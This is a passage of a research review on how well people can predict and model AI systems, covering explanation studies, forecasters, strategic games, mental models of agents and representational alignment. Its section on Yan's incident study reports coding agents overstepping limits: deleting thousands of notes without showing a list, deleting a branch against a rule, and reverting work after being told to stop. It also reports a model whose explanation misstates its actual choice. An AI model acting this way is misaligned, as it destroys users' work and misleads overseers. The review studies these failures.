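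After participants saw explanations, their overall accuracy in predicting the model rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but the evidence is thin. The gain amounts to about 14 predictions in 700 and could be chance. Participants also saw each explanation when answering the question a second time, so thinking about it twice may have helped. The much larger increase in confidence fits the earlier finding that explanations can raise trust without improving judgement much.

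The type of change mattered far more than the explanation. Participants often assumed that a similar question would get the same answer. In the full set of questions, that was true for about 60% to 65% of questions in the last three types and about half of the questions in the others. On questions with reversed assumptions, people predicted worse than chance. A researcher could therefore make people look good or bad at predicting a model by choosing which changes to test.

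Participants also wrote down their reasons. Explanations helped most when they contained a rule that the model then applied to the new question. In other cases, a persuasive but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct first guess.

Hong and Roth gave the same kind of test to two AI judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1. Explanations appeared to help them much more, raising scores by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1. But the judges could decline to predict, and Hong and Roth counted every refusal as a wrong answer. The next table shows GPT-4.1's results for GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, averaged over the seven types of change.

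| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the judge answered | 64% | 81% |
| Correct, of those it answered | 84% | 86% |
| Correct, of all questions | 54% | 70% |

Most of the 16-point gain came from answering more often. If GPT-4.1 had guessed at random whenever it declined to answer, its expected score would have risen from 72% to 79%, a gain of 7 points. The AI judges were also poor substitutes for people. On questions that both answered, they agreed with the human predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

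### Whether explanations contain useful information

AI predictors can still show whether an explanation contains information about what a model will do, even if people fail to use that information. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of inputs. Most inputs described a person, and the model made a yes/no judgement, such as whether a patient had heart disease. The second input in each pair came from the same real data and differed from the first in at most two features. Five AI predictors made a prediction for every pair, so they couldn't improve their scores by answering more often.

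The models' own explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible gain. They helped slightly more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, so they seem to contain some information about the model that wrote them, beyond good reasons for its answer.

Some explanations were badly misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men, although anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would go straight again.

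No explanation can make a model fully predictable if the model's answers to the same question vary. Mayne and colleagues calculated that a predictor who always knew the most likely answer of one model, Qwen3-32B, would achieve 78% of the possible gain, compared with the 36% achieved with the explanations.

Behaviour in ordinary conversations may be harder to explain. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI investigators find odd behaviour in models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, and test what caused it. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigators renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model misstated the range in 1 of 30.

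An AI predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, then read such conversations and judged whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It was right nearly three-quarters of the time. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve Claude's predictions. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

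The two studies may have had different results because their tasks differed. A patient description lists only a few features, so an explanation can include the one that decided the answer. In a real conversation, the deciding factor may be something nobody would think to mention, like the name of a parameter.

### When many outputs are acceptable

In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) test whether a model's explanation correctly narrows down the possible outputs. They don't require an exact prediction because, although a person can predict a "yes" exactly, nobody can predict every word of a news summary.

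They first have a model write a summary and explain what a summary should include. GPT-4 Turbo splits the explanation into separate points, such as "the key event" or "quotes", and writes new articles to which the explanation should apply. Human annotators check whether each point has a counterpart in the new article. If all of them do, the article counts as a fair test, and the annotators check which points also appear in the model's new summary. Then

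precision = points that appear in the new output / points in the explanation

An explanation that lists four points has a precision of 0.75 if the new summary covers three of them. Limpijankit and colleagues also measure generality, which is 1 minus the average similarity between the new inputs an explanation applies to. "Include the key event" applies to almost any article, so it is more general than "mention the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics".

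They tried the method on news summaries and medical advice. For medical advice, the explanation's points about the patient determine whether a new case is a fair test, and annotators look for the explanation's recommendations in the new output. Six students annotated the results, three for each task.

| Task | Explanation written | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summary | Before the output | 0.52 | 0.81 |
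| News summary | After the output | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | Before the output | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice | After the output | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Medical scores may be lower partly because a single new detail can change the right advice. The advice for a patient with chest pain during exercise might be to warm up properly, but if she mentions that she has just started taking a caffeine supplement, it might be to stop taking it. Measurement was also worse for medical advice, since GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of those explanations correctly, compared with 96% for news.

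The annotators compared the explanation with the output without making their own predictions, so precision doesn't measure what people would have predicted by themselves. There was also no baseline. Almost any news summary includes the key event, so an explanation can have high precision just by listing what every reader already expects. Precision also ignores whatever the output adds, so a summary that reprinted the whole article would score 1.

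### AI systems that predict other AI systems

Researchers can also predict a model's behavior without relying on people or explanations. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained AI "forecasters" that read one run of a reasoning model, including the prompt, the reasoning text and the answer. One forecaster predicted how likely the model was to give the same answer again. Another predicted how much less likely that answer would be without a given part of the prompt.

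The researchers found the true values by running the model ten times on every prompt and, for the second task, ten more times with each part removed in turn. A prompt with 12 parts would need 130 runs. They compared the forecasters with two much larger models that read the same text but were not trained for the task. The scores below are rank correlations for Qwen3.5-2B, where 1 means the predictor put all the cases in the right order and 0 means its order was unrelated to the right one.

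| Predictor | Repeating the answer | Effect of removing a part |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The forecasters also used less than a ten-thousandth of the larger models' computing power. Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning text contains information about future behaviour that ordinary reading misses. Their tests on a second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, support this for predicting repeated answers, where the forecaster's correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.32 without the reasoning text. The correlation barely changed (0.72 against 0.71) for predicting the effect of removing a part, so the reasoning text added little there.

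The forecasters' skill didn't transfer well to unfamiliar material. When the researchers tested them on a type of question they had not trained on, the correlations for repeated answers were between 0.01 and 0.24. Further training on the new questions raised these correlations.

Levy and colleagues argue that people have the same disadvantage as the larger models, because they also read the reasoning as ordinary English, but the study did not test people. The forecasters started as copies of the target model and learned from many of its runs, while the larger models had no such practice. People might also improve if they studied many runs and learned the results, just as workers improved when they learned where Marvin made mistakes.

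A forecaster could help a user without improving her mental model of the AI. If it gives an answer a 30% chance of recurring, she knows to check the answer, but not why the AI might answer differently next time. A high chance of recurring doesn't mean that the answer is right, because an AI can make the same mistake every time.

### What people expect of AI opponents

In some games, people can win money by predicting what an AI will do. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students each chose a number from 0 to 100 in groups of three. The player closest to two-thirds of the group's average won £3, and tied players split the prize.

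If everyone chose at random, the average would be about 50, and two-thirds of that is 33. Someone who expects the others to choose 33 should choose around 22, and someone who expects them to choose 22 should go lower still. The reasoning ends at zero, the only number at which nobody could do better by changing their choice alone. Most people stop well before that, so a person's choice gives some idea of how far they expect their opponents to reason.

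The students first played against each other and later against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the language models, and the share who chose zero rose from 4% to 15%. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six said the models could reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number, so that everyone would share the prize.

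Some of the drop could come from practice, because everyone played against people first. In one of the four sessions, this version of the game was also the first task. Without that session, the difference between the averages fell from 6 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant.

The models did not play as these 11 students expected. ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both chose 50, which someone might choose without thinking about the other players. A student who chose zero still won, because choices of 0, 50 and 50 make the target about 22, which is closer to zero than to 50. Any number below 50 beats two 50s, so students could be badly wrong about the models and still win. Barak and Costa-Gomes never asked students to predict the models' numbers, so for most participants, the only evidence of what they expected is the number they chose.

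Each of the two 50s was a single answer from a model that is now very old, and current models may play differently. The prompt told the models only that they faced two anonymous players. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses a similar prompt for an 18-player version and doesn't identify the other players either. A model might choose one number against students and another against other models, so people may need to predict what information it has about its opponents as well as how it reasons.

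### Predicting an agent over many steps

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent's behaviour includes its actions as well as its output. To test whether the developer can predict her agent, a researcher would have to decide whether one prediction covers the final result, the next action or the whole sequence of actions.

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people watched a simple scripted agent move around a grid and predicted its next five steps. Predicting an agent's steps gets much harder as tasks get longer, because prediction errors accumulate just as the agent's own mistakes do. After a person's first wrong prediction, her later ones may be about a situation that never arises. A researcher could show her what the agent did before asking for each new prediction, but that would be easier than what she faces when she leaves the agent to work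 alone.

The researcher must also decide how close a prediction has to be. Suppose the developer predicts five actions: the agent will edit two files, run the tests, delete the temporary files and run the tests again. The agent does all five and also deletes the largest folder. Her prediction has a precision of 1 by Limpijankit and colleagues' formula, because everything she listed happened. If the researcher instead counts the insertions needed to turn her list into the agent's, as Rabanser and colleagues do when they compare two runs, she is only one action off, even though that action destroyed the experiment. If the agent had done what she predicted but edited the two files in the opposite order, her error would have been larger by this count, even though no harm would have been done.

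To avoid borderline cases, Karvonen and colleagues count a behaviour as changed if its frequency moves by at least 50 percentage points and as unchanged if it moves by at most 15. They leave out everything in between. For agents, these thresholds would hide some of the most important changes. If an edit to the instructions raised the chance of an agent deleting a user's only copy of a file from 0% to 5%, the behaviour would count as unchanged.

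It may be more useful to ask the developer about consequences, such as how likely the agent is to delete a file it didn't create. The researcher could then compare the developer's probability with how often this happens over many runs. Those runs would take a lot of computing. Levy and colleagues left out one of their three datasets for Qwen3.5-2B because the model's reasoning was too long for their computing budget, and an agent's task can last for hours. Rare actions would need the most runs, since 100 runs would not reliably distinguish a 2% chance from a 5% one.

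## How is a person's mental model of an agent recorded and checked?

When a person wrongly predicts an agent's action, her mental model of the agent is probably mistaken or incomplete, but the prediction alone doesn't show where. Suppose a developer expects her agent to free disk space by deleting its own temporary files, and it deletes the largest folder instead. She may have misunderstood which files it treats as temporary, or she may not have known that it could reach that folder. To find out which, a researcher has to get her to express her beliefs about the agent, then compare them with how it works.

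### What each method records

Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, review the ways researchers do this. They wrote the paper in September 2026 to propose a workshop for the following year, and they argue that each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is. Those assumptions might be put like this:

| Method | What the person does | What the method assumes |
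|---|---|---|
| Interview | Answers questions about how the agent works | She can put her beliefs into words when asked |
| Thinking aloud | Says what she is thinking while she uses the agent | Her beliefs come to mind as she works |
| Teach-back | Explains the agent to somebody else | Her beliefs form a connected account |
| Ratings and quizzes | Rates what the agent can do, or marks statements true or false | Her beliefs are separate items that can be scored |
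| Drawing and card sorting | Draws the agent and what it connects to, or sorts its functions into groups | Her beliefs have a structure of parts and links |

Interviews, drawings and ratings give results that are hard to compare. A developer might say in an interview that her agent "cleans up after itself", draw it connected only to the project folder, and rate its ability to choose files for deletion at 4 out of 5. All three answers could come from the same beliefs, but only the drawing suggests that she thinks the agent can't reach her other folders. This difference between methods may be one reason why most practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they fully understood their agent, while almost half of those interviewed said they understood it only partly or not at all.

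An accurate record of a person's mental model can be of little use if the model is vague. In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (2025), 16 people did four search tasks with AI tools, and most of their mental models were too abstract to help them explain an individual search. Asking people about a belief can also create it. For example, a developer who has never wondered whether her agent can read her passwords will probably come up with an answer if asked.

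Researchers can avoid this by inferring beliefs from behaviour. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) proposes doing so from records of how people play games with an AI. But the same behaviour can come from different beliefs. If the developer refuses to let the agent delete a file, she may think it has picked the wrong one, or she may just want to look at the file later.

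*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of 88 studies, found that researchers look for four kinds of mental model. Functional models cover how a system behaves, structural models cover how it works inside, analogical models liken it to something familiar, and anthropomorphic models liken it to a person. So if one study reports that users see an agent as an assistant, and another reports that they don't know which files it can read, the two findings don't conflict. The review also found that researchers chose methods based more on the type of system and the habits of their field than on any theory of mental models.

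Agents make the problem harder. Sanchez and colleagues point out that agents are opaque, adapt, and act across files, applications and the web, so a false belief about them can do damage. Their example is a developer who thinks a coding agent can't read the files named in .gitignore, which lists files for version-control software to leave out. Programmers often keep passwords in such files. If the agent can read them, she may unknowingly send secrets to an outside company. *HCAI Agentic Systems* adds that the underlying models' output varies at random and that several agents may share one task, so a person may have no stable behaviour to learn from.

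A person's model of an agent can also change with the task. According to *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025), developers tend to treat an agent as a partner or tutor when they know less than it does, and as a tool or junior colleague when they know much more. An interview about bug fixing might therefore not show how the same developer thinks of her agent when it designs a web page.

### Knowing how a system works

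According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a good mental model helps a person interpret and predict how a system behaves and understand its limits. A quiz about the system's inner workings tests only part of this, and people who do well on it may not be better at catching the system's errors.

Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a cover letter with one. Half watched a video about how to use the tool. The other half watched a longer video that also explained how it produces its suggestions, and did better on three quiz questions about this. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some suggestions. The better-informed group accepted more of these faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters contained more errors per word.

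Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the tool may have made people trust it too much. That is possible, but one video was more than twice as long as the other, so the people who watched the longer one may just have been more tired. The result was the opposite in a pilot with eight people, where 11% of the suggestions accepted by the better-informed group were faulty, compared with 22% for the other group.

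The extra knowledge also helped little with this task. The researchers had planted the mistakes, so people couldn't use what they knew about how a language model continues a sentence to tell which suggestions contained them. The longer video explained that the tool filters its suggestions before showing them, so people with a correct picture of the tool may have wrongly assumed that it had already removed the bad ones.

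### Measuring the mismatch

Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tried to measure the difference between a person's mental model of a machine and the machine itself. They had 150 people teach a virtual robot to solve a sudoku-like puzzle, in which no token colour, shape or size may repeat within a row or column of a three-by-three grid.

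The robot could only learn from examples. In each of up to 25 rounds, the teacher showed it three tokens, and it learned whatever concept they illustrated. Three blue tokens taught it "blue", and three tokens of different shapes taught it that shapes must be unique. Teachers had to work this rule out for themselves. They also wrote down what they were trying to teach, in at most ten words, which the robot never saw. GPT-4 Turbo matched these words to a list of concepts the robot could learn. The score for the round was

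mismatch = 1 − (learned concepts that the teacher meant to teach / all learned concepts)

Suppose a teacher wants to teach a robot "unique colours" and shows it a blue, a red and a yellow token. If the robot learns only "unique colours", the mismatch is 0. If she wants to teach "large" but shows three small tokens, and the robot learns "small", the mismatch is 1. The mismatch is also 1 if the robot learns nothing.

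The formula doesn't count concepts that a teacher meant to teach but the robot didn't learn. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher means to teach unique shapes and unique colours, but two of her tokens are circles, so the robot learns only the rule about colours. The paper gives the mismatch as 0.5, but the formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0, because the robot learned one concept and she had meant to teach it. Dividing by the two concepts she meant to teach would give 0.5. This matters for agents because a user is often in most danger when she thinks an agent has taken in an instruction and it hasn't.

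Richter and colleagues divided the teachers into three groups of 50. One group got feedback based on their average mismatch so far. Another was told only whether the robot had learned anything in the last round, and the third got neither. Everyone saw the robot attempt the puzzle after every fifth round.

| Feedback | Average teaching score (out of 13) | "I have a correct mental model" (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
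| Mismatch score | 10.52 | 2.06 |
| Whether the robot learned anything | 9.54 | 2.24 |
| None | 8.88 | 2.28 |

Mismatch feedback clearly improved teaching compared with no feedback, but its advantage over the simpler feedback is doubtful. That difference was barely significant in a one-sided test, which tests for an effect in only one direction, and a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.10.

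The study also doesn't establish that the mismatch feedback improved anyone's mental model. Richter and colleagues did not compare the three groups' mismatch scores, and people who received the feedback were no more likely to say they understood how the robot learned. All the groups were very frustrated, averaging above 4 out of 5. Richter and colleagues suggest a simpler reason for the better teaching. The mismatch feedback didn't reward people when they taught the robot something by accident, so it may have steered them away from bad strategies without improving their understanding of how the robot worked.

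The score also relies on what teachers said they were trying to do, which isn't the same as what they believed the robot had learned. A teacher might write "unique shapes" while doubting that her tokens would work. The formula also requires a list of what the machine has learned. The virtual robot had one, with each concept switched on or off. Researchers can't read a similar list from a coding agent, so they would have to test whether it follows each of a developer's instructions.

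### Explaining only the difference

Researchers who study human teams use the term shared mental model for team members' common understanding of the task and of each other's roles. It helps them anticipate what the others will do. They don't all need to know the same things, but their beliefs need to be compatible where their work overlaps. Shared beliefs can still be false. If a developer and her agent both wrongly believe that an old backup is complete, they will work together smoothly until they need to restore from it.

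Model reconciliation is a way to restore shared understanding after a machine does something unexpected. In the classic version, a robot keeps a model of the world and its own abilities, along with an estimate of the user's model. When the user is surprised, the robot looks for the difference between the two models that accounts for the surprise and explains only that difference.

Suppose the developer's agent fixes a bug but doesn't run the tests. The agent's model includes three facts that it estimates are missing from hers: the disk is full, the tests are in a new folder, and someone has renamed the project. She would still expect the agent to run the tests if she knew about the new folder and the new name, but not if she knew that the disk was full. The agent therefore tells her only about the disk.

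The method depends on how well the agent estimates the user's model. If the agent wrongly assumes that she already knows about the disk, it won't tell her. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, consider it unrealistic to expect a robot to know the user's whole model, since spelling it out would be tedious for her. Their robot, an arm mounted on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments, uses the user's question to infer the relevant difference between its model and hers.

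If the user asks, for example, "Why can you not grasp the apple?", a language model picks out the action and the object. It then compares them with the robot's records in four steps:

1. It checks whether the robot knows this kind of object. The robot has no entry for a pineapple, so it would explain that it can't grasp one.
2. It checks whether the action is possible after all. If so, the robot says that it can do it.
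3. It checks whether the robot has located the object. If the user asks about a purple mug that the cameras haven't found, the robot says so.
4. It checks whether an unmet condition is blocking the action. To pour from a bottle, for instance, the robot must first be holding it. If no condition is blocking the action, the robot explains that it hasn't learned how to do it.

The search stops at the first step that explains the problem. The user can then correct the robot. For example, if the robot says the microwave is closed and the user replies that it is open, the robot changes its record.

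Besch and colleagues tested parts of this system on 40 simulated conversations, running each three times. The system's explanations were right in 100% of runs when the robot hadn't located an object and in 79% when a condition was blocking the action. Its suggestions for moving the wheelchair to get a better view were right in 78% of runs. A model given the same images but not the robot's records did considerably worse on all three.

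Many of the mistakes about blocked actions came from misread terms. The robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misread as an IKEA bag. When the researchers added a dictionary of such terms, accuracy rose from 79% to 92%. A coding agent could have the same problem if it interprets "temporary" differently than the developer does.

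One of the researchers graded the results, as did the language model that wrote the explanations. No users took part, so the percentages measure how often the robot gave the expected explanation, not whether it corrected anyone's mental model. The correction step assumes that the user is right. If she insists that a closed microwave is open, the robot will come to share her false belief.

Designers can also change the machine to fit what people already believe. *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2025) reports that users had conflicting mental models of a conversational question-answering system, and that adapting its behaviour to a user's model made conversations more successful. If most developers believe that an agent deletes only files it created, it may be safer to make the agent work that way than to correct every developer's belief.

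### What users get wrong about today's agents

For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, 31 people thought aloud as they used Operator and Manus to plan holidays, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000 on their own development. The interviewer sometimes asked them what they thought was happening and what they expected next. Many didn't know what the agent would do in response to a prompt. Some hesitated to send a prompt in case the agent did far more than they wanted, which the researchers call "prompt gambling". Others wrote very long first prompts because they thought they had to get everything right from the start.

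Some participants misunderstood their role in the task. While making slides, Operator repeatedly asked people to "Take Over" so they could sign in to Google Slides. Some thought they were being asked to make the slides themselves. "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me," one complained.

Participants also had trouble recognising failures. Fourteen of the 31 encountered at least one, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator often froze without an error message, and people blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. One didn't realise it was failing. OpenAI has since built Operator into another product, so these misunderstandings may be out of date. People with more experience of agents might have made fewer mistakes.

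Experienced developers have false beliefs about agents too, particularly about the agents' limits. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) studied 30 incidents that users of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI reported publicly on GitHub. Yan uses "perceived control contract" to mean the limit a person relies on when she lets an agent continue without asking her again. For each incident, Yan compared this limit with what the software enforced.

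| What went wrong | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The control worked, but the user couldn't see what it covered | 17 | Safety rules loaded only when the agent opened files with one particular tool |
| The user treated a written instruction as an enforced limit | 5 | A user asked to see a list before any deletion, but the agent deleted thousands of current notes |
| The user didn't know that the agent or tool could do something | 5 | A user's sign-in email address ended up in the project's change records |
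| The user understood the control, but it failed | 3 | An agent deleted a branch of a project despite an active rule against it |

In the first example, the agent edited files through shell commands, so the rules never loaded. The agent corrupted a file, and the user didn't notice until days later, after the damage had spread to the backups. The user had reasonably believed, based on the product's documentation, that the rules applied in that folder.

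Users also had false beliefs about what would happen when they stopped an agent. One typed "STOP" when Gemini CLI began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, but then ran a command to reverse its changes without checking whether this would destroy unsaved work. Mismatches can also make an agent do too little. In three incidents, the software blocked actions that the user had clearly authorised, and the user couldn't see which setting was responsible.

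Yan's collection, like others built from public incidents, can't show how often agents cross a limit. Yan's search returned 1,161 reports. Yan assessed about a hundred, mostly those that looked most informative, and selected incidents with enough detail to reconstruct. Unclear coverage was the cause in 17 of the selected incidents (57%), but that share may not hold for all such failures. Yan also classified every incident alone, and another researcher might have classified some of them differently.

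The selection also affects what the reports show about when people notice a problem. No user noticed one before the action began, nine noticed during it, five noticed afterwards but before any further effects, and 16 noticed only after damage had occurred. The zero is almost guaranteed because Yan included only incidents with real consequences, which excludes cases where a developer saw what her agent was about to do and stopped it in time.

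People can have too simple a picture of a system without feeling uneasy about it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, found that people had simpler mental models of chatbot services that involved outside companies than of those run by a single provider. They also trusted the services involving outside companies more and had fewer concerns about them. Waiting for users to express doubts is therefore a poor way to find their false beliefs.

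A researcher could instead directly test a user's beliefs about an agent's limits. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that designers should help users understand: what an agent can do, how it works with the interface, how far its access extends and what risks it brings. The researcher could ask the developer whether her agent can read the files listed in .gitignore, whether the rules in a folder still apply when it edits files through shell commands, and whether it will leave her files as they are if she stops it halfway through. After she answered, the researcher would test each case several times on a disposable copy of her project.

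Each wrong answer would identify a specific false belief, which neither a general rating of the user's understanding nor a failed prediction can do. But the test would cover only abilities the researcher knew about. In five of Yan's incidents, the user did not know the agent or tool could do what it did, and a researcher might not have thought to ask about that ability.

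## Do people and machines group things in the same way?

A developer may know which folders her AI agent can reach but not which ones it will treat as temporary. Whether she can predict this depends on whether she and the agent share a concept of "temporary". Researchers can't observe her concept directly. They can inspect the inside of some models, but they find long lists of numbers, none of them labelled "temporary". So they ask both people and models which things are alike and compare the answers.

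A representation is the pattern of numbers inside a model that stands for an input, such as the word "dog" or a picture of one. Representational alignment is the degree to which two minds or models treat the same things as similar and different. The numbers don't have to match. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point out in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that training the same system twice on the same data produces different numbers for "cat", because training starts from random values. But "cat" still relates to everything else in the same way.

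### Comparing two patterns of similarity

The standard method, representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience. In an influential early study, which *Representational maps in the brain* describes, Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared brain activity in people and monkeys looking at pictures of objects. They had recorded the two species in different ways and couldn't pair up individual brain cells, but they could compare which pictures each brain treated as similar. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, explain that the same method can compare a brain with a computer model or with a person's behaviour. It has four steps:

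1. Choose a set of items and record each system's response to every item. For a model, this is a list of numbers. For a person, it may be brain activity or a set of judgements.
2. Within each system, work out how different the responses are for every pair of items. With *n* items there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.
3. Correlate the two systems' lists of differences, often using only their rank order.
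4. Test whether the match is closer than chance would produce.

Suppose people and a machine each rank the six pairs that can be made from a dog, a wolf, a cat and a sofa, from most to least similar.

| Pair | People's rank | Machine's rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog–wolf | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Dog–cat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wolf–cat | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Cat–sofa | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Dog–sofa | 5 | 3 | 4 |
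| Wolf–sofa | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 22. With *m* pairs,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*m*(*m*² − 1))

which here is 1 − 132/210, or about 0.37. A value of 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse order. The machine seems to group by household, since it puts the dog and the cat with the sofa and leaves out the wolf. People seem to group by kind of animal. About a quarter of all random rankings of six pairs would match people's at least this well, so a real study needs many more items.

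The correlation doesn't show what the machine groups by. A second machine might rank the pairs in the order dog–wolf, wolf–sofa, dog–cat, wolf–cat, dog–sofa, cat–sofa, perhaps because the wolf and the sofa are both grey in its pictures. Its correlation with people is also 0.37, although its ranking differs from theirs only in where it places the pairs that include the sofa.

Language models can also match people more closely on individual ratings than on the pattern of similarities between items. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), models' ratings of sentences matched people's fairly well, but the match was much weaker under representational similarity analysis, which compares those patterns.

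### Odd-one-out choices

Individuals use rating scales differently, so many researchers instead show people three items and ask which is the odd one out. The choice implies that the other two are the most similar pair. How similar two items seem can also depend on the third. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which belong together as food if the third item is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine.

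Four items make four possible trios. The household machine's choice matches people's in only one of them (dog, cat and sofa, where both pick the sofa), while the second machine's choice matches in three. The two machines had identical rank correlations, so how human a model looks depends on the measure.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared how people and two models group objects. They took 4.7 million judgements in which 12,340 people had picked the odd one out of three pictured objects, drawn from a set of 1,854. They then gave the same trios to the models, as written descriptions for ChatGPT-3.5 and as pictures for Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0.

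Even 4.7 million judgements cover only 0.44% of the possible trios. To fill in the rest, Du and colleagues gave each object a weight on each of 66 dimensions, with no weight below zero. An almond, for example, has most of its weight on a dimension for food. The similarity S of two objects is the sum, over all dimensions, of their weights multiplied together. The predicted chance that *a* is the odd one out of *a*, *b* and *c* is then

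exp(S between *b* and *c*) / [exp(S between *a* and *b*) + exp(S between *a* and *c*) + exp(S between *b* and *c*)]

A computer adjusts the weights until these predictions fit the choices as well as possible. Du and colleagues did this separately for people and for each model, then looked for dimensions that matched.

Of the 66 dimensions for each model, 31 of ChatGPT's and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension. At a looser threshold of 0.2, humans and both models shared 38 dimensions. This overlap is real, but at a correlation of 0.4, one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. The matching totals aren't evidence of similarity, because the researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the human set.

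People had dimensions for red, white and black, but neither model had one for red or black, even though Gemini had seen the pictures. ChatGPT had only read descriptions. In one trio, people chose by redness, while ChatGPT chose by whether the objects were protective. ChatGPT also made some finer distinctions than people, such as separating frozen treats from hot drinks. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap across about 4,442 words. Language models captured aspects of human concepts that don't depend on the senses or movement, but not those that do.

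*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compared how people group objects with how a network trained only to classify pictures does. People grouped objects mostly by meaning, while the network relied more on how the objects looked. Many of the network's dimensions seemed to match human ones, but a direct comparison showed that they were only approximations. Two systems can both have a dimension that a researcher would label "round" and still differ in which objects they place there.

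Du and colleagues tested models that are now very old, so their results may not hold for current ones. The choice of task can also affect the results. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated how 30 concepts relate using more than one task, including listing features and judging trios of concepts. It concluded that people's answers across tasks fit one structure, but language models' answers did not.

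### Which language models group things as people do

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) looked for model features associated with human-like grouping. They asked each of 77 openly available models 35,000 questions about 128 concepts, such as lion, banjo and car. For each question, the model had to choose which of two items was more similar to a third.

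From the answers, they built a map for each model, with similar items close together. They then rotated, shifted and resized it to fit a map of people's judgements as closely as possible:

alignment = 1 − (squared distances that remain between matching points / total squared spread of the human map)

The strongest predictor of alignment was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Larger models were also more human-like, but size didn't independently predict alignment once the researchers accounted for other features, such as the width of the models' internal layers. Training on images as well as text didn't help, though few of the models were trained this way.

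Instruction tuning may bring a model's concepts closer to people's, or it may just make the model better at taking the test. A model that doesn't follow the question will answer erratically, so its map will be poor whatever its internal representations. Alignment correlated with scores on an instruction-following test at 0.68, which fits either explanation.

More capable models don't necessarily group things more like people do. Several open models came closer to human groupings than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, despite scoring much lower on a benchmark of difficult tasks. FastText, a far smaller and older system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, also did notably well.

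Alignment was higher for concrete concepts and typical examples, and lower for words with several meanings. The word "temporary", as a developer uses it, is abstract and ambiguous, so an agent may understand it less well than the results for concrete concepts such as lions and banjos suggest.

### Training a model on human similarity judgements

Researchers can also train models to group things more like people do. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) did this with vision models in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. Vision models often recognise that two breeds of dog are alike but miss broader connections, such as the fact that dogs and fish are both animals.

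Human judgements are expensive to collect, so the team first adjusted one large vision model to imitate the judgements people had already made about the 1,854 objects. This "teacher" model was then given trios of pictures from a much larger collection, and it assigned a probability to each possible choice. Finally, the team trained other vision models to reproduce those probabilities, which also conveyed how uncertain each choice was.

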